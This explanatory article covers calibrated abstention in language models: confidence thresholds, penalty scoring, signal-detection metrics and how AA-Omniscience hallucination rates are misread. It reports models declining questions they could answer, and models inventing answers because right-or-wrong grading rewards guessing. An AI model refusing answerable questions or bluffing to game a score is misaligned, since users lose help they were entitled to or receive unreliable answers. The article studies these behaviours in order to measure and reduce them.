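# Calibrated abstention in instruction-following language models: answering more questions without more wrong answers

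## What abstention is, and why training can cause too much of it

A language model abstains when it declines to give a definite answer because it cannot answer reliably, most simply by saying "I don't know". Developers want this behaviour because a confident wrong answer can do more damage than no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight and asks how much to give. The question leaves out the dog's weight, so any specific dose the model gave would be made up.

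Recent models still often answer when they should abstain. In the tests behind *Jev in Medicine* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol got 94.6% of the answerable medical questions right, but it chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of the 162 questions where that was the correct choice. Nobody had told it that the set contained such questions. Developers can train a model to decline more often, but this training often causes needless abstentions, in which the model declines questions it would have answered correctly.

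Language models' habit of answering comes from how developers train them. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. It can then continue a text but does not reliably act as an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model with pretraining only, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Instruction tuning turns a pretrained model into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce example responses to example prompts. Preference tuning then shifts the style towards responses that people like, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check.

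Pretraining leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, which its fluent writing can hide. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove for a simplified setting that the share of a pretrained model's answers that are invented is at least about the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should invent at least about a fifth of the birthdays it gives. Later training stages are supposed to correct this, but most benchmarks grade "I don't know" as an error, so models can score higher by guessing.

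### Four ways of not answering

For example, a developer might put a museum's notice in a model's prompt so that the model can answer visitors' questions. The notice reads "Monday to Friday, 10:00 to 17:00" and doesn't mention weekends. The model should tell a visitor that the museum closes at 17:00 on Tuesday, but if asked about Sunday, it should say that the notice gives no Sunday hours. "Closed on Sundays" would be a guess, since many museums open at weekends and this notice may cover only part of the week.

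The Sunday reply is an abstention. Other replies look like it and have different causes:

- **Safety refusal.** A visitor asks how to switch off the alarm in the coin gallery. The model may well have the information, and it declines because its training marks the request as harmful.
- **Clarifying question.** A visitor asks how late the museum is open tomorrow, and the model asks which day tomorrow is. One more word from the visitor settles the matter.
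- **Denying the premise.** A visitor asks why the museum closes at noon on Tuesdays. The model replies that it closes at 17:00, which is a definite claim, and the notice supports it.

Researchers differ on which replies count as abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues include clarifying questions and corrected premises. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and includes safety refusals. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) notes that standard safety evaluations often score a clarifying question as a refusal. An abstention rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which replies it includes.

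The behaviours are not fully separate inside a model either. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compared the internal activity of the small model Qwen3-4B on questions that call for declining with its activity on near-identical questions that do not. This gave one direction of activity each for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. The directions overlapped weakly, with cosine similarities between 0.09 and 0.19 (0 means unrelated, 1 identical), but the overlap still had effects. After the harmful-request direction was subtracted, the model named an invented actress for a film character it had failed to recognise a moment earlier. Weakening safety refusals can apparently weaken abstention too, though the evidence comes from two small models.

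### Unanswerable questions and unknown questions

The Sunday question is unanswerable because nobody could settle it from the notice alone. If a visitor asks what year the museum was founded, with no document in the prompt, the question does have an answer, but it is an unknown question for a model that didn't learn the date in pretraining. For a model that did, it is an ordinary question.

A developer can write the right reply to the Sunday question once and use it for every model, but the right reply to the founding-year question depends on the model being trained. If the developer labels that question "I don't know" and the model has learned the date, the example teaches the model to abstain needlessly.

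Wen and colleagues group the reasons for abstaining under the query, model knowledge and human values. They score each from 0 to 1: how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response fit human values. An ideal system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers if all three are 1. In all other cases, it follows a rule the designer chooses. The Sunday question fails on answerability, the founding-year question fails on confidence for some models, and the alarm question fails on values.

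Test sets sometimes blur the line between questions that are unanswerable because of the query and those that are unanswerable because of what the model knows. Itai and colleagues' example of an ambiguous query, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", fits the first category, since it becomes answerable once the asker specifies the 2006 film. To test model knowledge, they use questions such as who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. No model could know its author, so this is strictly an unanswerable question with a false premise, and a model could pass the test while being bad at recognizing what it doesn't know.

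Kirichenko and colleagues divide their 20 datasets into six scenarios: answers nobody knows, false premises, stale information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. Only staleness depends on the model, because it depends on when the model's training data ends. The other five may still need to be treated separately from one another. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained simple detectors to tell from a model's internal state whether a question is unanswerable. The detectors transferred well between datasets whose questions were unanswerable for the same reason, such as missing information in maths problems. Detectors trained on single questions failed in dialogue, where they had to recognise when the conversation had supplied enough information to answer.

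### Willingness to decline and ability to discriminate

A model given both weekday and Sunday questions can make two kinds of error. It can invent Sunday hours, or decline a weekday question it would have got right. Suppose three models each receive 50 questions of each kind and read the hours off correctly whenever they answer a weekday question. They might do as follows.

| Model | Weekday questions declined (needless abstentions) | Sunday questions answered (wrong answers) | Coverage | Attempted accuracy | d′ | c |
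|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 20 | 60% | 67% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Cautious | 20 | 10 | 40% | 75% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Discerning | 5 | 5 | 50% | 90% | 2.6 | 0 |

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. Attempted accuracy is the share of those answers that are right, and selective risk is the share that are wrong.

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well an observer tells two things apart from how readily the observer reports one of them. Let H be the share of Sunday questions the model declines and F the share of weekday questions it declines. Then

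d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A lower c means more willingness to decline.

The bold and cautious models have the same d′. Suppose a model gives each question a score for how well the notice supports an answer, and declines when the score falls below a threshold. The scores for weekday and Sunday questions overlap, so raising the threshold makes the model decline more of both. Changing only the model's willingness to answer therefore always reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. The discerning model makes fewer errors of both kinds because its scores overlap less. The cautious model has higher attempted accuracy than the bold one even though it is no better at telling the questions apart, so attempted accuracy is a poor guide on its own.

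A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time. Calibration does not guarantee discrimination. A model that gets 64% of its answers right and assigns 64% confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help in choosing which questions to decline.

Poorly targeted abstention can prevent more right answers than wrong ones, as it did in an experiment with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave it 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it got 63.7% right. They then added an option to decline and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. Its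 accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only to 69.1%. Per thousand questions, wrong answers fell by 229 and right answers by 337, so it would probably have got most of the declined questions right.

On other questions from the same source, GPT-4o tended to give its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher probability about 90% of the time. A strict cut-off on that probability should therefore have saved many of the answers lost to abstention.

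Models can do much better than declining at random. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. If o4-mini had declined at random until it answered the same share of questions, it would have got about 12% right and 36% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini did far better, though the two models may also differ in what they know.

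Even selective abstention can lose right answers. Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models from late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline when the two answers disagreed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

### What instructions and training change

Many of the easy interventions act mainly on willingness. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, which are instructions a developer places before a conversation. Every model was more inclined to refuse under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. With other factors set aside, the type of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in willingness and 8% of the variation in discrimination. The identity of the model accounted for 91% of the variation in discrimination. These were safety refusals,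 and the three proprietary models were tested on only about 30 requests each, but the pattern is what one would expect if an instruction can change how willing a model is to answer but does little to change how well it tells safe requests from unsafe ones.

Kumaran and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they steered Gemma 3 27B by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it ran. Between the most cautious setting and the most confident, coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%, and attempted accuracy fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Out of a hundred questions, right answers rose from about 20 to about 50, and wrong answers rose from about 14 to about 43. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

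A single accuracy figure can hide whether a model abstains too often or too rarely. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to call an outside tool. One rarely called the tool even when it should, and the other called it on most examples. Scoring matched pairs of tasks makes such a bias harder to miss. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks for AI agents, in which one small change turns a task the agent should carry out into one it should decline. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

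SFT can change willingness, discrimination or both, and the danger is that it mostly changes willingness. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on several hundred questions about Sunday hours, each with the reply that the notice does not give them. The model can reproduce all of these replies by learning to give the same answer to any question about opening hours. It would then give that answer for Tuesday too, because nothing in the examples distinguishes Tuesday from Sunday. Wen and colleagues conclude from the studies they survey that SFT on abstention examples improves abstention but can also lead to too much of it.

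Training can also improve discrimination. Dong and colleagues built many of their questions by placing the same tool in opposite situations, such as a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one, so that the tool's name alone was not enough to answer correctly. Training on the correct labels made models better at telling when to act. It also changed how readily they acted, so a developer who trains this way still has to check how readily the trained model acts.

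## Deciding how sure the model must be before it answers

How readily a model should answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. A scoring rule makes this exact. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L.

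Answering therefore beats declining when

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t, below which the model should decline to answer. Solving for L gives L = t/(1 − t), so a developer who wants the model to answer only when it is more than 75% sure should set a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1 and 9. The penalty is also the number of right answers needed to offset one wrong one, which may be easier to judge than a probability.

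The threshold is the minimum confidence the model needs to answer. A calibrated model with a threshold of 0.75 will usually get well over 75% of its attempted answers right, because its confidence in most of them is above 0.75.

Declining can also have a cost, since the user still needs an answer and has to look elsewhere. If it costs c points (unrelated to the c of signal detection), answering pays when p(1 + L) − L > −c, which gives

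p > (L − c)/(1 + L).

With a penalty of L = 3 for a wrong answer, adding a penalty of c = 0.4 for declining lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 2.6/4 = 0.65. If the two penalties are equal, the threshold is zero and the model should always answer.

Researchers write the basic rule, without the extra cost c, on several scales. With a threshold of 0.75, four common versions look like this:

| Version | Right | Declined | Wrong |
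|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Credit for declining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Points relative to the threshold | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Costs (lower is better) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

Kalai and colleagues use the first two, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the third. All four lead to the same decisions, because they differ only in their zero point, the size of their unit and whether they count gains or losses.

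### Chow's reject rule

The oldest version of this rule dates from 1970, when C. K. Chow worked out how confident a pattern-recognition system must be to classify an input instead of rejecting it. If the penalty is 1 for an error and r for a rejection, the system should classify only when its most likely label has a probability above 1 − r. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) shows that penalizing errors leads to the same rule with r = 1 − t, where t is the confidence threshold.

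Chow's rule doesn't require an exact confidence estimate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when r = 0.2, a system only has to determine whether the probability is above 0.8, so it makes the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96.

The model's confidence must still fall on the correct side of the threshold. Chow assumed that the system knew the true probabilities, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls such exact knowledge impossible in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), earlier research had found that Chow's rule performs badly when the estimates are far off. Language models have the same problem. A model that is 90% confident in answers it gets right 60% of the time will give them at a threshold of 0.75, when it should decline.

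The effect of a threshold also depends on the number of possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a model with a threshold below 0.5 never declines. On an open question, such as a stranger's birthday, the best guess may have a probability below 0.01, so the model declines even with a low threshold.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

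Most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so L and the threshold are both 0. A randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average it scores better than "I don't know".

OpenAI's September 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the article by Kalai and colleagues, proves that right-or-wrong grading always favors guessing over declining. Whatever a model's beliefs about the correct answer, at least one answer has some chance of earning the point, and declining has none. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because the model still gains by guessing whenever a search fails to settle the question. The paper compares models to students who bluff in exams, though students also learn outside school that bluffing can backfire. Developers choose training data, methods and models largely by benchmark scores,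 so they may keep selecting for guessing even while they try to reduce invented answers.

The researchers examined ten benchmarks that developers and leaderboards relied on in mid-2025 to find out how common this grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair response with flaws such as factual errors gets 5 or 6. An invented answer could therefore still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

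The choice of L, the number of points deducted for a wrong answer, can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai and colleagues ran two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA without telling them how wrong answers would count. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini ranks higher once L exceeds about 0.08. At L = 1, GPT-5-mini averages −0.05 points a question and o4-mini −0.56, both below the zero a model would get by declining every question.

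### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Exam designers have long used penalties to discourage guessing. India's JEE, an engineering entrance exam, is one example, and the American SAT used to be another. Candidates usually know the penalty in advance and can work out when a guess is worthwhile. OpenAI's paper proposes the same for language models. Each question would come with a statement of the threshold, the penalty t/(1 − t) for a mistake and the zero points for "I don't know". (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint for 3.)

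Many earlier tests penalized errors, but most did not state the penalty in the prompt. Rankings then depend on which model's level of caution happens to match the hidden penalty. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can be best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. The paper also recommends stating thresholds in mainstream benchmarks. It argues that a separate test for invented answers would do little while most other tests still reward guessing.

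Kalai and colleagues repeated the SimpleQA run with a prompt telling GPT-5-mini that only right answers would earn credit. Its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and it got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. It answered about 62 more questions in every hundred but gained only about 6 right answers, which suggests it would have got about 9% of the declined questions right. By the break-even rule, declining those questions was the better choice for any penalty above about 0.1.

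Kalai and colleagues then tested whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt an error-reducing method described earlier, in which a model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy grading, the method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, it raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models improved as well. With no penalty, a version that picked the better of the two answers instead of declining also helped slightly. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by declining every question.

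These results show that models respond to a stated rule but do not follow it exactly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

### Objections to the threshold approach

A penalty for wrong answers encourages a model to decline, but the model still has to judge how likely it is to be right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that models may be unable to separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough. In the studies they review, a randomly chosen right answer typically gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 70% to 85% of the time. The figure of about 90% for GPT-4o came from multiple-choice questions.

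Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and gives a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 71% of the time. Cutting its error rate to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of its right answers, a loss they call a "utility tax". When that 71% figure was raised to 85%, the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 95% or more. Under the break-even rule, which does not require a 5% error rate, the model abstains only where avoiding wrong answers is worth more than the right answers it gives up, so the loss is small when the penalty for a wrong answer is low.

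Yona and colleagues would rather have the model answer and express its doubt than decline. Suppose it is 60% confident in its answer to each of a group of questions. With a threshold of 75%, it declines them all and loses the 60% it would have got right. If it answers "I think it was 1912, but I'm not certain", the user gets the information and a warning. Yona and colleagues argue that a model can flag a single date or line of code without hedging the whole response, in reply to developers who may object that users prefer decisive answers.

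Kalai and colleagues accept that right, wrong and declined are crude categories and would like benchmarks to handle phrases such as "I would guess". They also point out that some users ignore warnings about low confidence, and for them it may be better to withhold the answer. In the rule, a hedge lowers L only for readers who heed it, so the model can offer those readers a hedged answer at a lower confidence than a plain one.

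A threshold also cannot stop a wrong answer that the model is sure of. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) similarly argues that better calibration helps but does not correct a model whose internal picture of the world is wrong. Correcting such errors requires better knowledge or access to documents. Even then, OpenAI notes, some questions remain unanswerable.

It is less clear how much guessing would disappear if benchmarks changed. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but do not separate the two empirically. They prove that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing, but the proof cannot show what share of a model's invented answers comes from that grading.

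### Choosing a threshold for a particular use

People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so the developer usually has to choose one. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. To set the threshold, the developer has to estimate roughly how much harm each kind of error does relative to the value of a right answer.

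Nurses might use a medical lookup tool to check maximum doses. A wrong answer could injure a patient, and the nurse may not notice the mistake. If the tool declines to answer, the nurse spends a minute checking the hospital's drug reference. If the developer sets L = 9 and c = 0.2, the threshold is 8.8/10 = 0.88. An L of 9 is low for a dangerous drug, where nine right answers would hardly make up for one wrong one.

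A novelist using a brainstorming aid, by contrast, asks for historical events that might inspire a plot and will look up any that seem promising. A false suggestion wastes a little time, while a refusal to suggest anything defeats the tool's purpose. With L = 0.25 and c = 0.15, the threshold is 0.1/1.25 = 0.08.

Suppose both tools use the same calibrated model and each receives 100 questions. The model is 95% confident on 40 of them, 60% on 30, 30% on 20 and 5% on the remaining 10. The medical tool should decline 60 questions, and the brainstorming aid should decline 10. The table gives the expected total score if the model declines its least confident answers first.

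| Questions declined | Medical lookup | Brainstorming aid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −192 | 53.5 |
| 30 | −76 | 48 |
| 60 | 8 | 28.5 |

At 10 abstentions the medical tool does far more harm than good, and at 60 the brainstorming aid loses almost half its value. At a compromise of 30, the medical tool still does much more harm than good. Training a model with a single penalty causes a similar problem. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that this builds in one attitude to risk. The model then cannot adapt to users who need another.

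A fixed abstention rate can also fail within a single use. If the nurses' next 100 questions are all routine and the model is 95% confident on each, a threshold of 0.88 lets it answer them all. A fixed abstention rate of 60% would make it decline 60 of them, about 57 of which it would have answered correctly.

The threshold may need to vary from question to question. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejecting depends on the case. A nurse who asks the medical tool for a ward's phone extension does not need the same protection as one who asks for a dose. The cost of declining also depends on who deals with the question next. *UtilityBench* (2026) points to research on systems that consider how well a human expert performs when deciding whether to pass a case to that expert. If a pharmacist is on call, the cost of declining a dose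 question is low. If no pharmacist or drug reference is available at night, the developer might set that cost at 2, which would lower the threshold from 0.88 to 0.7.

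## Counting right, wrong and declined answers

To find out whether a model declines the right questions, a developer has to know how it would have answered them. Suppose a museum's staff put 100 visitor questions to their assistant, then make it answer each one it declined. These forced answers show which answerable questions are known, meaning the model gets them right when it has to answer, and which are unknown. The remaining questions, like the one about Sunday hours, are unanswerable.

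| Questions | Answered right | Answered wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known (60) | 48 | 0 | 12 |
| Unknown (20) | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Unanswerable (20) | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| All (100) | 48 | 16 | 36 |

A model can get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. A model that guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its score on multiple-choice questions exaggerates how much it knows when it is forced to answer. The test designer also has to decide whether correcting a question's false premise counts as a right answer or as an abstention.

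### Six rates from one table

| Rate | Calculation | Result | A useless way to do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | answered ÷ all questions | 64/100 = 64% | Answer everything |
| Attempted accuracy | right ÷ answered | 48/64 = 75% | Answer only the surest question |
| Abstention recall | unknown and unanswerable questions declined ÷ all unknown and unanswerable questions | 24/40 = 60% | Decline everything |
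| Abstention precision | unknown and unanswerable questions declined ÷ all questions declined | 24/36 = 67% | Decline only the most hopeless question |
| Needless abstention rate | known questions declined ÷ all known questions | 12/60 = 20% | Never decline |
| Net score | 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions | 32 | Decline everything, for a score of 0 that still beats many weak models |

Abstention recall and the needless abstention rate work well as a pair. They are the H and F in the formula for d′, and neither changes with the mix of questions. Attempted accuracy and abstention precision do change with it. If visitors asked 240 known questions instead of 60 and the assistant behaved as before, it would answer 192 of them and decline 48. Its attempted accuracy would rise from 75% to 92%, and its abstention precision would fall from 67% to 33%. A test of mostly unanswerable questions therefore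 overstates abstention precision if real users mostly ask things the model knows.

Abstention recall combines unanswerable and unknown questions, which can hide a weakness on one of them. The assistant declined 80% of the unanswerable questions but only 40% of the unknown ones, so it is much worse at recognizing when it doesn't know an answer than when the notice doesn't give one.

"Needless abstention" can also refer to different fractions, so a reader comparing two reports has to check which one each report uses. The assistant's 12 needless abstentions are 20% of the known questions, 33% of the questions it declined and 12% of all questions.

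The net score uses a penalty of L = 1 for each wrong answer. Under the nurses' penalty of 9, the same 48 right and 16 wrong answers would score −96 instead of 32. A model with 32 right answers, no wrong ones and 68 abstentions would score 32 under either penalty, so the nurses would much prefer it. Expected calibration error compares the model's confidence with its accuracy, but none of the six rates uses confidence.

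Developers often publish even less information than the bottom row of the table contains. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the other 27.9% of questions the newer model got wrong and how many it declined. OpenAI reported right, wrong and declined answers separately when it compared o4-mini with GPT-5-thinking-mini.

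### AA-Omniscience

The company Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks AI models, runs a large public comparison that counts wrong and declined answers separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A GPT-5 agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed or rewrote ambiguous ones, so that each has one short answer. Models answer without search or documents. The prompt tells them to say so if they do not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

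A grading model sorts the responses into c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted. Three figures follow:

accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The hallucination rate has a different denominator from the other two. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. Jackson and colleagues intend it to show how likely a model is to answer wrongly when it doesn't know.

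The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected others, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference between those figures is the share of wrong answers, about 12%. Partial answers and abstentions make up the remaining 9%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly, which is about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, it could be from 51% to 63%.

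The lowest rates on the same test are 4%, for Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon, and 8%, for Liquid AI's small model LFM3-1.7B. The number of wrong answers each rate represents depends on how many questions the model gets right.

Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy must lie between 45% and about 66%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives the lower limit, reporting that the model has the lowest hallucination rate among those that get at least 45% right. The upper limit comes from the net scores. Three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top places with 67, 65 and 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon's net score is at most 64. At a hallucination rate of 4.2%, its accuracy is then at most 66%. Between 1% and 2% of its responses are therefore wrong, and between 33% and 53% are partial answers or abstentions.

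The table sets these figures beside some from the first version. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published rates and scores.

| Model and version of the test | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 45–66% | 1–2% | 33–53% | 43–64 | 4% |
| GPT-5 (high), v1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
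| Claude 4.1 Opus, v1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, v1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |

Fable 5.2 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also more wrong ones, so the choice between them depends on the penalty L. Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher once L exceeds a value between 1.2 and 3.5, depending on its exact accuracy. On these figures, Gemini 4 Carbon would be the better choice for the nurses' dose tool, and Fable 5.2 would be better for the novelist's brainstorming aid.

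LFM3-1.7B probably answers few of the questions correctly. It scores 6 on an overall index of nine evaluations, according to Artificial Analysis' *Liquid AI* page, and Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tend to get more of these questions right. A model with a hallucination rate of 8% gives more wrong answers than right ones if its accuracy is below about 7.4%. If LFM3-1.7B got 5% right, for example, about 7.6% of its responses would be wrong, and it would be right on only 40% of the questions it attempted. Fable 5.2 is right on about 87% of the questions it attempts, not counting partial answers. The lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis listed in an earlier copy of the first version's results was 1%, for the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B.

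### Misreading the hallucination rate

A common mistake is to read the hallucination rate as a share of all answers. The summary of Voss's article says Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time", about twice the largest share of wrong answers it could have given. The same mistake would give Fable 5.2 57 wrong answers per hundred questions instead of 12. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a newsletter item, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro 54% accuracy and an 88% rate. Those can't be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100%. If the 88% applies only to the 46% of questions the model did not get right, it answered about 40% of all questions wrong, which fits its reported net score of 13.

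Comparing the rates of two models can mislead in the same way. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) reports a rate of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 28% for the open model GLM-5.2, and describes GPT-5.5 as hallucinating three times as much. GPT-5.5 would give three times as many wrong answers only if both models got the same number of questions right. Artificial Analysis reported 57% accuracy for GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting. Combined with the 86% rate, that implies about 37 wrong answers per hundred questions. If GLM-5.2 got 30% right, it would give about 20 wrong answers per hundred, so GPT-5.5 would give about twice as many.

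The rate has one advantage over the net score, which is that easy questions do not affect it. If Artificial Analysis removed 40 of every hundred questions, all of which Fable 5.2 gets right, the model's accuracy would fall from 79% to 65% and its net score from 67 to 45, but its hallucination rate would stay at 57%. This makes the rate useful for studying what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. *Behold Mythos!* reported that Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5, had the highest accuracy and net score on the first version but ranked 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it lacked the right one.

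Needless abstentions improve the hallucination rate, which is its most serious flaw for anyone trying to reduce them. Fable 5.2 answers 79 of every hundred questions correctly. If it declined 20 of those, it would still give 12 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would fall from 57% to 29%. Its net score would also fall, from 67 to 47, so a reader who saw both figures would notice the loss of correct answers.

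Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The higher weight on accuracy usually discourages needless abstention, but not for a model like Fable 5.2. If, in every hundred questions, it declined one more that it could answer correctly, it would lose 0.10 index points for lower accuracy and gain 0.13 for a lower hallucination rate. The net gain is tiny and disappears once the model declines more than about seven such questions per hundred, but an index meant to reward knowledge should not raise a model's score at all for withholding it.

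The net score has the opposite weakness for models that know little. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among their 36 models. They suggest halving the penalty for a wrong answer, which would lower the break-even confidence from 50% to 33%. A score of 0 is now far from the top, although it would still be higher than that of any model with more wrong answers than right ones.

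Like many earlier tests, AA-Omniscience does not state its penalty in the prompt. A model that interpreted the instruction strictly and answered only when 90% sure would lose points by declining questions it was 70% sure about.

AA-Omniscience cannot show how many abstentions are needless. It has no unanswerable questions, and Artificial Analysis does not make models answer the questions they decline. Needless abstentions can make up at most 9% of Fable 5.2's responses. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the maximum is between 33% and 53%, and the published figures would be the same whether it could have correctly answered none or most of the questions it declined.

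### Results in system cards

Developers also run similar tests and report the results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the public part of AA-Omniscience. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without search and graded each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention.

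Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, or 57 on Artificial Analysis' scale. This was slightly below the score of its predecessor, Mythos 5, though within the margin of error, and above those of all other Claude models. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers.

Since the net score hardly moved, Mythos 5.1 must have added about as many wrong answers as right ones. If the two models otherwise answered alike, it got about half of the additional questions right. That is neutral at a penalty of 1, better for the brainstorming aid and clearly worse for the dose tool. It also suggests that Mythos 5 had been declining many questions it could have got right, though confirming this would require forcing Mythos 5 to answer them.

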